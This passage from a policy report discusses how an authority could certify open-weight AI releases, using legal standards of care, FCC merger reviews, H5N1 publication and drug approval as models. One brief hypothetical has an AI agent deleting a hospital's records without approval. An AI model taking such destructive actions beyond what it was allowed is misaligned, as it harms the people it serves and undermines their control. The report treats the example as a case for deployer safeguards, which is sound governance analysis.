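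European pollution law uses a more demanding standard, best available techniques. The Industrial Emissions Directive defines these as the most effective methods that are economically and technically viable for an industry to use at scale. For open weights, they would probably include worst-case fine-tuning tests, a monitored stage before release and outside testing. Thinking Machines did both kinds of testing for Inkling. It studied what fine-tuning could bring out of the model and gave four organisations early access, each to test for a different kind of harm: general misuse, harm to vulnerable users, help with weapons and hacking, and loss of control.

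This standard would leave out tamper-resistant methods that have worked only in small experiments. It would also rise as methods improved, if the authority kept its list up to date. But the best available technique may be ineffective, so a developer could adopt everything on the list without making the release much safer.

British workplace law requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator, bases its guidance on a 1949 case about a coal mine. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that the mine's owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and could omit a measure only if the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk. Unlike the Hand formula, which requires a measure only if it costs less than the harm it prevents, the British test can require one that costs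 more. The employer also has to prove the disproportion, which would suit certification because the applicant knows its own costs best.

If an authority treated a cost of more than three times the benefit as grossly disproportionate, early access would still be required in the hospital example. So would the prizes, which cost 1.8 times their benefit, but not the built-in safeguard, which costs 9.6 times its benefit. Under HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, assessors subtract the employer's own gains from the cost. If the prizes also saved the developer $0.2 million in later repairs, their net cost would fall to $0.7 million.

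HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable* identifies the design stage as having the greatest potential for reducing risk. For a model, that means before training. If a developer skipped a data filter, an authority should judge whether the filter was reasonable by what it would have cost before training, not by the cost of retraining. Otherwise, developers could make a precaution unreasonable by delaying it.

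Of the three standards, reasonable practicability suits certification best. A standard based on industry custom rewards an industry for doing little, while a list of techniques can replace asking whether they work. The authority could still use such a list as a minimum and require the applicant to justify leaving out any further measure.

### When no safeguard lasts

Suppose a developer filters its data, trains the model to refuse, gives defenders two months' early access and pays outside testers. The testers still remove every built-in safeguard in a week. Has the developer taken reasonable measures?

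One view is that a developer that did everything it could while publishing the weights has met its duty, because reasonable care does not require a developer to guarantee success. Hand accepted that a barge's attendant must sometimes go ashore, since "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". SB 1000 likewise limits the duty to mark content to what is technically feasible. Courts in negligence cases also tend to judge how carefully someone carried out an activity, and seldom whether they should have done it at all. On this view, if the result is too dangerous, legislators should ban it openly.

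The opposing answer is that the developer left out one feasible measure. It could have kept the weights private, as Meta did with Muse Wonder. The developer could then still offer hosted fine-tuning, which Thinking Machines believes provides most of the benefits of openness, but users who need their own copy would lose a good deal.

An assessor who counts withholding as a precaution must still weigh its cost, so this approach does not ban open weights. Suppose that hosting the model instead of publishing it would cost users and the developer $60 million over the two years. If the expected harm from publishing is $10 million, publication is reasonable under both the Hand formula and the threefold version of the British test. Now suppose that the release also creates a one-in-5,000 chance of a biological attack that would cost $500 billion. That adds $100 million of expected harm, and both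 tests would then require withholding. The developer has made the same effort in each case, so effort alone cannot determine whether a release should go ahead.

The second answer is therefore better for a law that requires only reasonable care. Unlike a barge owner, who can call the attendant back next time, a developer cannot reverse publication. The choice matters less for a certificate with three criteria, because the assessor judges the remaining risk and the public benefit separately. The assessor can then use the misuse criterion mainly to judge measures short of withholding the model entirely, such as delaying release or releasing a weaker version, as long as a good mark for effort never offsets a failure on risk.

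### Dividing duties by control

Buytaert, who says he firmly supports open weights, argues that each party should be responsible for what it controls. The developer controls training, testing and the decision to publish. A hosting site controls what it tells users about a model's origin, how it checks files and who can download them. The deployer, a company that builds a product with the model, decides which data and tools the model can reach, which actions need a person's approval and what the system records. Users are responsible for deliberate misuse. He compares this to road safety, where carmakers certify that their vehicles meet government standards, drivers must pass a test, and bars can lose their licences.

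The *Anna C* judgment divided the loss in much the same way. The barge's owner bore none of the damage from the collision, because an attendant aboard could not have prevented the barge from breaking loose. The owner bore a third of the damage from the sinking, because an attendant would have noticed the leak and called for help. The companies responsible for the careless mooring bore the rest.

Under this argument, deployers bear much of the duty to prevent accidents. If an AI agent deletes a hospital's records, the company that let the agent delete records without approval or a backup was best placed to prevent the loss. The developer may never have heard of the hospital. Making developers pay for every such mistake would discourage open releases without making hospitals configure their systems better.

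The argument is much weaker for deliberate misuse, because the attacker is the deployer. A gang that runs a model on its own machines will not add an approval step to protect its victims. Hosts may slow the gang down, but the developer was the last party both able and willing to prevent the harm. Buytaert accepts that publication could be the last point at which anyone can meaningfully control a model that makes catastrophe much easier. He would let a government block a release only on clear evidence that the release would make mass-casualty or comparable harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open model had crossed that threshold, but he thought one eventually would.

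His test excludes fraud and smaller attacks, which he would leave to the other rules. Under the Hand formula, those harms can still justify precautions that put little burden on the developer, even if they would never justify a ban. An applicant should therefore name who is responsible for each measure in its plan and show that they have agreed to carry it out. A developer should get no credit for a safeguard that depends on an anonymous downloader's cooperation.

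### Questions for the assessor

The assessor can put the same five questions to every measure in the application, whoever is responsible for it.

| Question | Evidence to request | Inadequate answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the measure exist? | Dated records, the person in charge and the exact weights covered | A policy that promises a reporting channel nobody staffs |
| Does it work? | Results with and without it, including on an altered copy if it is built into the weights | A high refusal rate on the unmodified model |
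| For how long? | The cheapest known way around it, in money and time, and what remains once copies circulate | "We monitor all use", when monitoring ends at publication |
| At what cost? | Net cost to the developer and to legitimate users, compared with the harm prevented | The price of retraining, when filtering was affordable at the start |
| Who checked? | The testers' names, access, funding and full findings, delivered before release | The developer's own assessment, with a full report to follow |

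## Applying a public-interest test

A model can meet the criteria for incident risk and misuse mitigation and still not benefit the public. A public-interest test requires the applicant to show that the release would do some good. American phone companies that want to merge face a similar test. They have to persuade the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the airwaves, that transferring their licences would serve the public interest, so they cannot go ahead if the evidence is evenly balanced. Two manufacturers could merge in that situation, because a government that objects has to persuade a court that the merger would harm competition.

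Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires a developer to show that a release benefits anyone. A state could add such a test even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, which Rep. Sara Jacobs says sets a minimum that states can exceed. Anyone designing a test for open-weight releases has to borrow from other fields, and licence transfers, dangerous pathogen research and medicines each offer a working procedure.

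### Giving the words a meaning

An undefined public-interest test would let an official refuse almost anything. American broadcasters have been held to a public-interest standard since 1934, and Brotman (2017) finds in *Revisiting the broadcast public interest standard in communications law and regulation* that Congress, the courts and the FCC have been unclear for decades about what it means.

Courts give "public interest" some meaning by tying it to the purposes of the statute that contains it. In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), the Supreme Court held that an energy regulator could not use its public-interest duty to ban job discrimination by the companies it regulated, however desirable that was, because Congress had given it the job of securing energy at fair prices. An agency has more freedom when it weighs the statute's own purposes against each other. In a later case on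 newspapers that owned broadcasting stations, the Court let the FCC weigh the policies in the first instance and held that diversity of ownership need not always prevail.

A certification statute would have to list its purposes. If it named only safety and competition, an authority could not refuse a model because officials disliked its politics or approve one because the developer had promised to build a factory.

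### Licence transfers: the phone merger of 2019

The FCC set out its procedure in *Applications of T-Mobile US, Inc., and Sprint Corporation* (2019), its decision on a merger between the two smallest national mobile networks. The FCC first checks that the deal breaks no statute or rule. It then looks for harms to the purposes of the Communications Act and asks whether narrowly tailored conditions could cure them. It considers benefits only after that, and the companies must prove that these are more likely than not. If the FCC cannot find that the deal serves the public interest, it sends the case to a hearing. The applicant bears the burden of proof at the hearing, although the U.S. Code lets the FCC decide who must prove a point that an objector has raised.

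The FCC had no common unit for comparing phone bills with network coverage. Its economic simulation predicted upward pressure on prices, but the companies expected to bring fast 5G service to 88% of Americans by 2025, 50% more people than they were likely to reach separately. The FCC got the 50% figure by comparing the merged company's expected coverage with each company's internal plans, so it counted only the coverage the merger would add.

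It then divided the public into groups, and thought better service would probably outweigh higher prices for rural customers and for people who cared most about quality. It was not confident about city customers who cared most about cost, so it required the companies to sell Boost Mobile, Sprint's prepaid brand. The planned buyer was DISH, a satellite television company that promised to build a new national network. The commissioners approved the merger three to two. In *Commissioner Starks on the Sprint/T-Mobile Transaction*, one of the dissenters called the weighing vague and the conditions too loosely drafted to enforce.

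The new network did not last. In 2025 EchoStar, which by then owned DISH, missed interest payments and agreed to sell much of its spectrum to AT&T and SpaceX. The FCC approved AT&T's share in *Applications of AT&T Mobility II LLC and EchoStar Corporation* (2026), finding that it was unlikely to harm competition and noting that the spectrum might otherwise go unused. Boost survives as a brand that relies on AT&T's network. Capacity's *FCC approves $40bn EchoStar spectrum sale to AT&T and SpaceX* (2026) calls the sale the end of the country's most ambitious attempt to build a fourth national operator. Some antitrust experts blame the regulators of 2019, according to Bloomberg Law's *EchoStar Airwaves Sale Spells Death for 4-Player Mobile Market* (2025), which adds that Americans pay some of the highest wireless bills in the world.

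The merger may still have been justified, since the better coverage may have outweighed the harm. But the FCC had relied on a third company's conduct over many years to remedy a harm that began on the day of the merger. A regulator can at least pursue a phone company for breaking a promise, or refuse its next application. An authority that certified open weights based on promises about later conduct would face the same problem and could not take the model back. It should accept only conditions that the developer can meet before publication, or that somebody has already paid for.

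### Pathogen research: the H5N1 papers

The closest precedent for publishing model weights is a dispute over publishing two scientific papers. In 2011, laboratories led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. The researchers argued that knowing the dangerous mutations would help health agencies watch for them in nature. Critics feared that the papers would serve as instructions for making the altered virus.

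In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. Officials then looked for a practical way to send those details only to scientists who needed them, and found none. In March 2012 the board considered revised papers that described the danger more precisely, and changed its advice. It backed Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both appeared in full within three months.

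The board had no formal burden of proof to apply. In practice, the people who wanted to withhold something had to justify it, because the work was finished and scientists normally publish. The US health department reversed this burden in 2017, with a framework that the government has since replaced. Reviewers considered the most dangerous experiments before the department funded them. They asked whether the benefits to society justified the risks, whether the laboratory could do the work safely, and whether any safer method could answer the question equally well. They weighed the answers without a formula and could recommend changes to the experiment as a condition of funding.

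The question about safer methods is the most useful one for an authority to borrow. A developer may show that its model would speed up vaccine research, but that benefit doesn't justify publishing the weights if researchers could do the same work through a monitored service. The move to earlier review also matters, because once a model is finished, the developer has spent the money and users are waiting. An authority should therefore say before training which benefits it will count.

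### Medicines: natalizumab

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must supply substantial evidence from well-controlled studies that the drug works. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then considers the severity of the disease, the existing treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks and any ways to manage them. For each, FDA reviewers record the evidence, the uncertainties and the reasons for their conclusion. They approve a drug for particular uses, so a side effect that would rule out a headache pill may be acceptable in a cancer drug.

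In November 2004 the FDA approved natalizumab for multiple sclerosis, after a trial in which it cut relapses by about two-thirds. The makers withdrew it three months later because some patients had developed a rare and often fatal brain infection. Researchers later put the risk at about one in 1,000 for people treated for an average of 18 months. Patients told the FDA they would accept that risk, and in June 2006 the agency allowed the drug back on the market. Only registered doctors, clinics and patients could use it, and staff had to check for symptoms before every infusion.

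Natalizumab was as effective in 2005, when it was withdrawn, as in 2006, when the FDA allowed it back on the market. The FDA could accept the drug's risk because it could see who received it, learn of new infections and stop the supply again. The patients who took the risk also benefited from the drug and had agreed to the risk. An authority certifying open weights can't track everyone who has them or recall them, and the people at risk may not have benefited or consented. A patient who dies because of an attack on a hospital may never have heard of the model. The authority should therefore demand more benefit for the same risk than the FDA would.

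### Showing the benefits of one release

The July 2026 letter organised by Nvidia defended open weights in general, but an applicant has to show what its own release would add to the open models and services people already have.

The authority should measure benefits against the same baseline as risks. Otherwise a developer could argue that its model adds no danger because equally capable models are already public, and then claim credit for benefits those models already provide. If the model is no better than public models at anything, it adds little risk and little benefit. A release is most attractive when the model is ordinary at hacking and biology but unusually good at something useful, such as translating a language that other models handle poorly.

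Research is the benefit with the clearest examples, such as the outside safety work that followed DeepSeek-R1's release. An applicant could file letters from named research groups describing experiments they cannot do through a hosted service or on an older open model. Many proposed experiments will fail the older-model condition, because a general method for reading a model's internal calculations can often be developed on last year's weights. A study of an ability that only the new model has would meet that condition.

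Price is the best evidence of a release's effect on competition. Models such as DeepSeek V4-Pro lower the cost of legitimate work as well as attacks. An applicant could report what independent hosts will charge for the model and compare it with the price of the cheapest existing service of equal quality on the tasks customers buy. The authority would also have to decide whether a lower price is a gain to the public or a transfer from sellers to buyers. If a firm pays $40,000 instead of $100,000 for work it was already buying, its $60,000 gain may be largely the seller's loss. Work that nobody could afford before is a public gain however the authority treats such transfers.

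People gain privacy and local control when they run a model on their own hardware. But most people who use a trillion-weight model will rent access from a host, which can see their requests much as a closed provider can. The applicant should state what hardware the model needs and how many of its expected users own that hardware.

National independence is a benefit with some of the most concrete evidence behind it. When American export rules led Anthropic to disable two models worldwide in June 2026, a foreign ministry that held its own weights could have kept working. In the United States, the Manhattan Institute and others worry instead about reliance on Chinese models. An applicant could name public bodies that intend to switch to its model and say what they use now. A country or region's first good model adds much more independence than its fifth.

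Because of this benefit, the authority must also decide whose interest counts. The FCC treats American technological leadership as a public benefit, and a national AI authority would probably do the same. It would be inconsistent, however, to count only domestic benefits while ignoring attacks abroad, or to count benefits worldwide but only domestic victims.

The claim about defence is the hardest to judge, because a model that can find flaws for a hospital's security team can also find them for a criminal gang. An applicant could test the claim by giving security teams early access and reporting how many serious flaws they found, how many they repaired before publication and how many they would have missed with existing tools. If defenders can already use a better closed model, the open one mainly helps those who cannot afford the closed model or cannot send their code to an outside company.

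A trial is better evidence than a forecast for all of these benefits. AT&T received special permission to use some of EchoStar's spectrum before the FCC had ruled on the sale. Within weeks it was using that spectrum at 23,000 sites, and download speeds had risen by as much as 80%, according to the FCC (2026). A hosted preview similarly lets a developer measure benefits before anyone has to decide whether to release the weights.

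### Other costs, and who bears them

An incident count leaves out several harms. Spam and fake reviews may waste millions of people's time without causing any single event serious enough to record. A fault such as excessive flattery may persist for years in copies that nobody updates. Publication also gives the model to rival states and their armed forces, and it ends the period when defenders have an ability that most attackers lack. A wealthy company might publish a model for free to drive out smaller competitors that depend on selling theirs, which would lower prices at first but could raise them later. The applicant should address each of these harms, and outsiders should be able to add to the list.

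The authority should then set out gains and losses by group, as the FCC did with rural and city customers. In the hospital example, the release adds $10 million of expected harm over two years. Suppose that publishing the weights is worth $60 million more to users and the developer than hosting the model, with $50 million of that going to software companies and $10 million to everyone else. The total gain is much larger than the harm. But the hospitals and their patients bear nearly all of the harm and receive little of the gain, and the software companies have no reason to compensate them.

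A condition could correct some of this. When the FCC approved the EchoStar sale, it required the company to put $2.4 billion in escrow for qualifying claims. Tower companies held unpaid contracts worth more than $9 billion at the time. A developer could likewise pay into a fund for victims before it publishes a model, or pay for security reviews that hospitals receive free. Judging by the EchoStar figures, such funds may cover only part of the loss, and they can't help victims if nobody can trace an attack to the model. Money is also inadequate compensation for deaths, so a release that fails on risk should not pass because the developer offers compensation.

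### Hurdle, override or balance

Legislators could include a public-interest test in certification in three ways. They could require a release to stay within the risk limit and also do more good than harm. They could allow a release to exceed the limit if its benefits are large enough. Or they could drop the limit and weigh all the risks and benefits together.

The table applies each rule to four invented releases, all with reasonable measures against misuse. The limit on added harm is $12.5 million, which equals 0.125 hospital incidents a year for two years at $50 million each. The override requires benefits at least three times the harm.

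| Release | Added harm | Added benefit | Further hurdle | Override | Single balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another general chatbot | $1 million | $0.5 million | Refuse | Certify | Refuse |
| The model in the hospital example | $10 million | $60 million | Certify | Certify | Certify |
| A very strong coding model | $30 million | $40 million | Refuse | Refuse | Certify |
| A model for research on rare diseases | $30 million | $200 million | Refuse | Certify | Certify |

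Only the hospital model gets the same result under every version of the test. A developer of coding models would lobby for a balancing test, and a developer of mediocre chatbots would lobby for an override.

Weighing all benefits against all harms in a single balance is attractive because it allows every release that does more good than harm, but developers can easily inflate the benefits. Suppose a model adds $100 million of expected harm through a small chance of a biological attack. The developer could outweigh that by claiming the model will save 150,000 programmers $1,000 each. Nobody could check the claim before release, and the people who might die in the attack would have gained nothing from the programmers' savings.

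The FCC seems to have become warier of balancing harms against benefits. According to JD Supra, its 2017 decision on the merger between CenturyLink and Level 3 was a sign that it would do elaborate balancing less often and attach fewer conditions unrelated to the merger's harms. In the 2019 decision, it considered benefits after dealing with harms.

A further hurdle is the safest of the three options, but it would exclude the rare-disease model, which looks like a serious loss. The loss would be smaller if researchers could get $170 million of the $200 million benefit through a safer method, such as a monitored service. Publishing the weights would then add only $30 million, no more than the harm it would cause, so the model would also fail under the override and the balance. If the work required the weights, for instance because patients' records could not leave dozens of separate hospitals,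 the case for an override would be much stronger.

Refusing the chatbot under the hurdle is harder to defend. Most products reach the market without proof that they benefit the public, and rejecting harmless ones would be a poor use of an authority's time. The FCC starts from the view that letting licence holders transfer their licences freely clearly benefits the public. An authority could similarly presume that a release serves the public interest if its added harm is below, say, $2 million, unless an objector shows otherwise. The applicant would have to prove benefits only if the added harm was above that level, and would have to prove greater benefits as the harm approached the limit.

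With that presumption, the public-interest test is best used as a further hurdle for harms that could kill thousands. For fraud and similar harms, from which society can recover, legislators could reasonably add a public-interest override, provided the developer shows that no hosted or weaker version would serve the public nearly as well.

### The option of waiting

An authority can also postpone the decision. Because publication cannot be undone, waiting is valuable whenever the authority might learn something that would change its mind. The value depends on how soon somebody else publishes a comparable model, because after that the release adds little harm or benefit.

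Take the hospital model again. If it is as safe as it looks, publishing it brings a net benefit of about $2.1 million a month, which is $50 million spread over 24 months. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the tests have missed something and that publication would really cause a net loss of $20 million a month. Suppose also that three more months of testing would settle the question. Then

**gain from waiting = (0.05 × $20 million × months until an equal model appears) − (0.95 × $2.1 million × 3)**

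The second part, the cost of the delay, is about $6 million. The first part grows by $1 million for every month that the model would have no equal. If an equal model is two years away, waiting gains a net $18 million. At six months the two parts cancel out, and at four months waiting loses $2 million.

The result is only as reliable as the assessor's forecast of how soon another open model will match the applicant's. DeepSeek and Alibaba matched gpt-oss within weeks, which would make a three-month delay hard to justify. The dates on which one open model has overtaken another would be a better guide for this forecast than estimates of how far open models trail closed ones, which show how long people have to wait for an open version of a closed model's abilities.

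The sum also assumes the rival model is safe. If the rival has the same hidden danger, waiting does not prevent the harm, though testers may still find the danger in time to warn hospitals. Delay also harms users less if the developer offers the model as a service in the meantime, since only people who need their own copy go without.

Delays tend to grow. The FCC aims to decide on mergers within 180 days, but its count for T-Mobile and Sprint had passed 300 days by the time it decided, even though it had paused the count three times. Some objectors still wanted another round of comments. The FCC refused, partly because the parties had already discussed the main conditions for months. An authority that postpones a certificate should state the question it wants answered, the test it will use to answer it and the date on which it will decide.

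### Vagueness, favour and incumbents

Starks's complaint about vague weighing could apply to almost any public-interest decision. Publishing the factors helps, particularly if the authority also publishes its baseline, its limit on harm and the multiple of benefits it requires. Two assessors could still disagree about whether a model is worth $40 million or $100 million to the public, but they would be disagreeing about a specific figure, and an applicant could see which piece of its evidence was too weak.

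Political favour is a more serious danger. In *Applications for Consent to the Transfer of Control of TEGNA Inc* (2026), the FCC's Media Bureau allowed the broadcaster Nexstar to buy a rival, Tegna. The purchase let Nexstar reach 54.5% of the national audience, above the FCC's limit of 39%. The bureau waived the limit, reasoning that larger station groups could bargain better with the national networks and invest more in local news. It relied on commitments that Nexstar had filed on the day of the decision, too late for anyone to comment. Cablefax's *Nexstar closes Tegna acquisition* notes that President Trump had voiced support for the deal. In *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2026), Gomez objected that the bureau had acted behind closed doors and without the authority to decide such questions.

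The case shows that publishing the steps and giving written reasons, as the bureau did, cannot guarantee a fair decision, though it does not prove that the president's support decided the outcome. The Cato Institute makes a related complaint that the FCC uses merger reviews to extract concessions it could not obtain through a general rule. An AI authority might be tempted to do the same, for example by certifying a model only if it answers political questions in a way the government likes.

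The best protection is to restrict conditions to harms that the release itself would cause. In 2019 the FCC described its conditions as "narrowly tailored" and "transaction-specific". In the two 2026 decisions, the staff wrote "transaction-related", which allows broader conditions. A statute on open-weight releases should use the stricter wording and require the authority to publish any commitment from the developer at least a few weeks before relying on it. Presumptions in favor of approving low-risk models and refusing high-risk ones would also help, because officials would have to explain any exception.

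A public-interest test may also favour large companies, which can afford economists and lawyers and can use the procedure against competitors. T-Mobile asked the FCC to deny or put conditions on AT&T's purchase from EchoStar without claiming that the purchase would harm competition. Sellers of closed models would have similar reasons to object to a free rival. A small open developer might be suspicious of such an objection, as Masnick is of Anthropic's position on open weights.

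The authority could require objectors to prove the harms they allege, as American law already allows the FCC to do. It should also not count a competitor's lost sales as a harm to the public. The presumption for low-risk releases would spare most small developers the cost of proving benefits. A small company with a very capable model would still need the same evidence as a large company, because its weights could do the same damage. The authority could pay for the small company's trials and recover the cost from fees on larger applicants.

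## Who certifies, on what proof, and what follows

Certification can depend as much on who judges a release, and how sure they have to be, as on the model itself. Timing matters too, because an authority loses most of its power over open weights once they are online. No law yet sets out a full certification procedure, but recent bills and proposals contain many of the parts.

### The applicant's file

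A developer could present its evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Operators of British nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms already write them. The writer starts with a main claim, divides it into narrower, testable claims, and attaches evidence for each.

For attacks on hospitals, the main claim might be that the release adds no more than 0.125 serious incidents a year. The narrower claims might cover how well an altered copy hacks, how many criminals would use it and how quickly hospitals could respond. If the main claim needs all three to be true, and the applicant is 90% sure of each, it can be only about 73% sure of the main claim (0.9³, if the errors are independent). Results that are each reassuring can therefore support a fairly weak conclusion. The safety frameworks that SB 53 requires don't reveal this weakness,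 because they describe how a company makes decisions and don't make the case for a particular release.

The file also has to list what the applicant does not know. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Its safety case, finished the year before, had missed the danger. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had left many hazards unresolved. A developer of open-weight models makes the same mistake if it argues that its new model is safe because nobody has reported harm from its last one.

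An oil company can revise its safety case as it learns more and stop work in the meantime, but a developer releasing open weights has to close each gap in its case before publication or widen its risk estimate to allow for it. The assessor should add to the list of gaps, since applicants are unlikely to find all the weaknesses in their own argument.

### Who should judge it

| Assessor | What it can see | What may bend its judgment |
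|---|---|---|
| The developer | Everything, including failed tests and abandoned training runs | Money already spent and a launch date |
| An evaluator the developer hires | Whatever the contract allows | Hope of further work |
| An accredited body | Whatever the law entitles it to demand | Hope of further work, if developers still choose it, against fear of losing its accreditation |
| A government agency | Other applicants' files and secret intelligence about attackers | Politics and a shortage of skilled staff |

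METR's review of gpt-oss showed the limits of the second arrangement, since OpenAI did not share its thresholds for dangerous capability. Under the Illinois law, AI companies choose and pay their own auditors. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects this to cause a race to the bottom, as auditors compete to cause the least trouble. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would make this worse because, Hashim reports, it would let evaluators certify themselves, with no licence and no standards to meet.

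Bills commonly forbid payment that depends on the result. California's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, does this for "independent verification organizations", private assessors that a state agency will approve. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets them charge the company they assess a market rate but requires them to be free of its control. The payment ban stops a company from paying more for a pass, but an evaluator who gives a fail can still lose the next contract.

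The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as pending in a House committee, has a stronger remedy. A verifier would need a federal licence and would have to submit its methods for approval. It would lose the licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the fault and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give verifiers a reason to be strict, but with open weights the penalty would come only after the model had been released and could not be recalled.

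Two other features of the bill fit open releases badly. Verifiers would continually assess a developer's framework and practices, so a company could be in good standing and still publish a model that no verifier had examined closely. Also, only "very large" developers would need a verifier, so smaller companies would be exempt however dangerous their models were. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines very large developers as companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

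A better way to deal with assessors' hope of further work is to stop developers choosing who assesses them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each job. The fees would be opt-in, but a certifying authority could make payment a condition of applying.

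Certification doesn't help if assessors lack sound methods. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law for relying on third-party audits whose methods do not yet exist. California's agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for assessors.

Government agencies don't depend on developers' fees, but they have other weaknesses. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 has the National Security Agency (NSA) both set a secret threshold for hacking ability and decide which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the agency could catch an error. It suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, do the assessment and leave the decision to the agencies.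 Those centres depend on government money rather than developers' money, so they may hesitate to contradict the government.

Capacity is the other weakness. In June the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) put the annual budget of CAISI, the federal evaluator, at $15 million and proposed $100 million. Many advocates want the government in charge anyway. In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), 20 organisations asked the Senate to let the government set binding standards and to require independent audits. California's government made similar recommendations in November.

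In the most promising arrangement, a public agency would publish the thresholds, a clearinghouse would assign an accredited assessor to test the model, and a different official would decide whether to certify it and give written reasons. The developer would still do most of the testing, because it knows the model best, but an assessor it did not choose would check the results.

### How sure the authority has to be

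"Reasonable assurance", a term from financial auditing, means high but not absolute confidence. It has no fixed percentage, though 95% is a fair illustration. A "preponderance of the evidence" means more likely than not. A standard of "no unreasonable risk" has no fixed level of confidence, because what counts as unreasonable depends on how bad the harm would be and how much the public would benefit.

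In the hospital example, the estimated range was 0.001 to 0.15 added incidents a year and the limit was 0.125. If the estimates follow the same bell curve on a logarithmic scale as before, the chance that the true figure is within the limit is about 93%. The release passes on a preponderance of the evidence but narrowly fails a 95% test. Under the third standard, the authority would use the average of the whole range, about 0.04 incidents a year. At $50 million each, that is $4 million over two years, so a release worth $60 million to the public would pass. If the remaining 7% were the chance of exceeding a limit on deaths from an epidemic, the authority could reasonably refuse certification.

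The evidence will often be weaker than this. Suppose the applicant has run no uplift trial, and the assessor can only put the chance of staying within the limit between 40% and 90%. The table shows how the preponderance standard applies with the burden of proof on each side in turn.

| Chance that the release is within the limit | Applicant must prove that it is | Authority must prove that it is not |
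|---|---|---|
| 93% | Publish | Publish |
| Between 40% and 90% | Do not publish | Publish |
| 10% | Do not publish | Do not publish |

The burden of proof decides the case only when the evidence is thin, but it also affects how much evidence anyone collects. A developer that can publish unless the authority proves danger may be better off not running the trial.

American chemicals law had this problem. Under a 1976 act, companies had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new chemical, but had no general duty to test it first. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office cited an EPA estimate that only about 15% of the notices included health or safety test data. Since Congress changed the law in 2016, the EPA must restrict any new chemical it has too little information to judge.

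Current AI bills mostly put the burden of proof on the government. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have to justify an emergency order at a hearing if the developer requested one. Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The court would give no deference to the department or to the independent evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking would do to the developer, users and the public. Hashim cites the objection that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from releasing the model. If its evidence were thin, the government would probably lose under either bill, and it would seldom get another chance to block an open-weight model.

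Legislators could leave the burden of proof on the government and still require the developer to produce the evidence. The authority would have to show that a release was too dangerous, but it could count a missing test against the developer. That would remove most of the developer's incentive to avoid testing.

### The clock and what silence means

Review periods in current proposals are short. Under the executive order, participating developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. That is enough time to check a file but not to produce one, since the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues alone took eight weeks. An authority should therefore begin the review period only when the file is complete.

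The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then stop the release with a provisional order, which would expire after 45 days. A final order could follow, and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. If the Secretary missed either deadline, the developer could publish the model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, these orders would be the only way for any federal body to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

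Under the MONITOR Act, a model could not be released if the agency didn't respond, so an understaffed agency could block a harmless model indefinitely without giving a reason. Under US chemicals law before 2016, a company could go ahead with a new chemical if the EPA did nothing for 90 days. Now the company has to wait for a finding, and the EPA must refund the fee if it misses the deadline.

An authority could choose between these rules based on the first test results. If a model scores well below the level that counts as dangerous, even after being altered, the authority's failure to respond should count as approval. If the model scores near that level, a failure to respond should count as a refusal, but the developer should be able to ask a court to order the authority to decide by a fixed date.

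### After publication

Revoking a certificate does not remove copies of weights that are already public. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and that companies have verified ways to carry it out. A law that follows this advice would need a separate rule for open weights, as SB 1047 did.

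The authority can keep more control by issuing a separate certificate for each stage of a release, from hosted use to publication of the weights. It could revoke the certificates for stages before publication with full effect. The FRONTIER Act offers a starting point by naming the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification" that may need a new risk assessment, even if the model has been on sale for months.

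Revocation could also have legal consequences for the developer. Under an early version of SB 813, private bodies would have certified models and withdrawn certificates from those that no longer met the requirements. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reports that courts would have presumed a developer had taken reasonable care if its model was certified when the injury occurred. Legislators dropped the idea. Under the enacted law, nobody has to hire an assessor, and an audit is relevant in court but not conclusive.

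The early version was awkward for open weights because a developer that lost its certificate would also have lost its protection from liability for later injuries caused by copies it could not withdraw. That would have made developers careful, but might also have deterred them from applying. A fairer rule would protect a developer that had disclosed everything it knew before publication, and remove the protection from one that had hidden a bad result.

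A law could also require hosting sites and cloud companies to stop distributing or running a model within a few days of revocation. They could recognise exact copies by a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file. But any change to the weights changes the fingerprint, so they would need other ways to detect altered copies.

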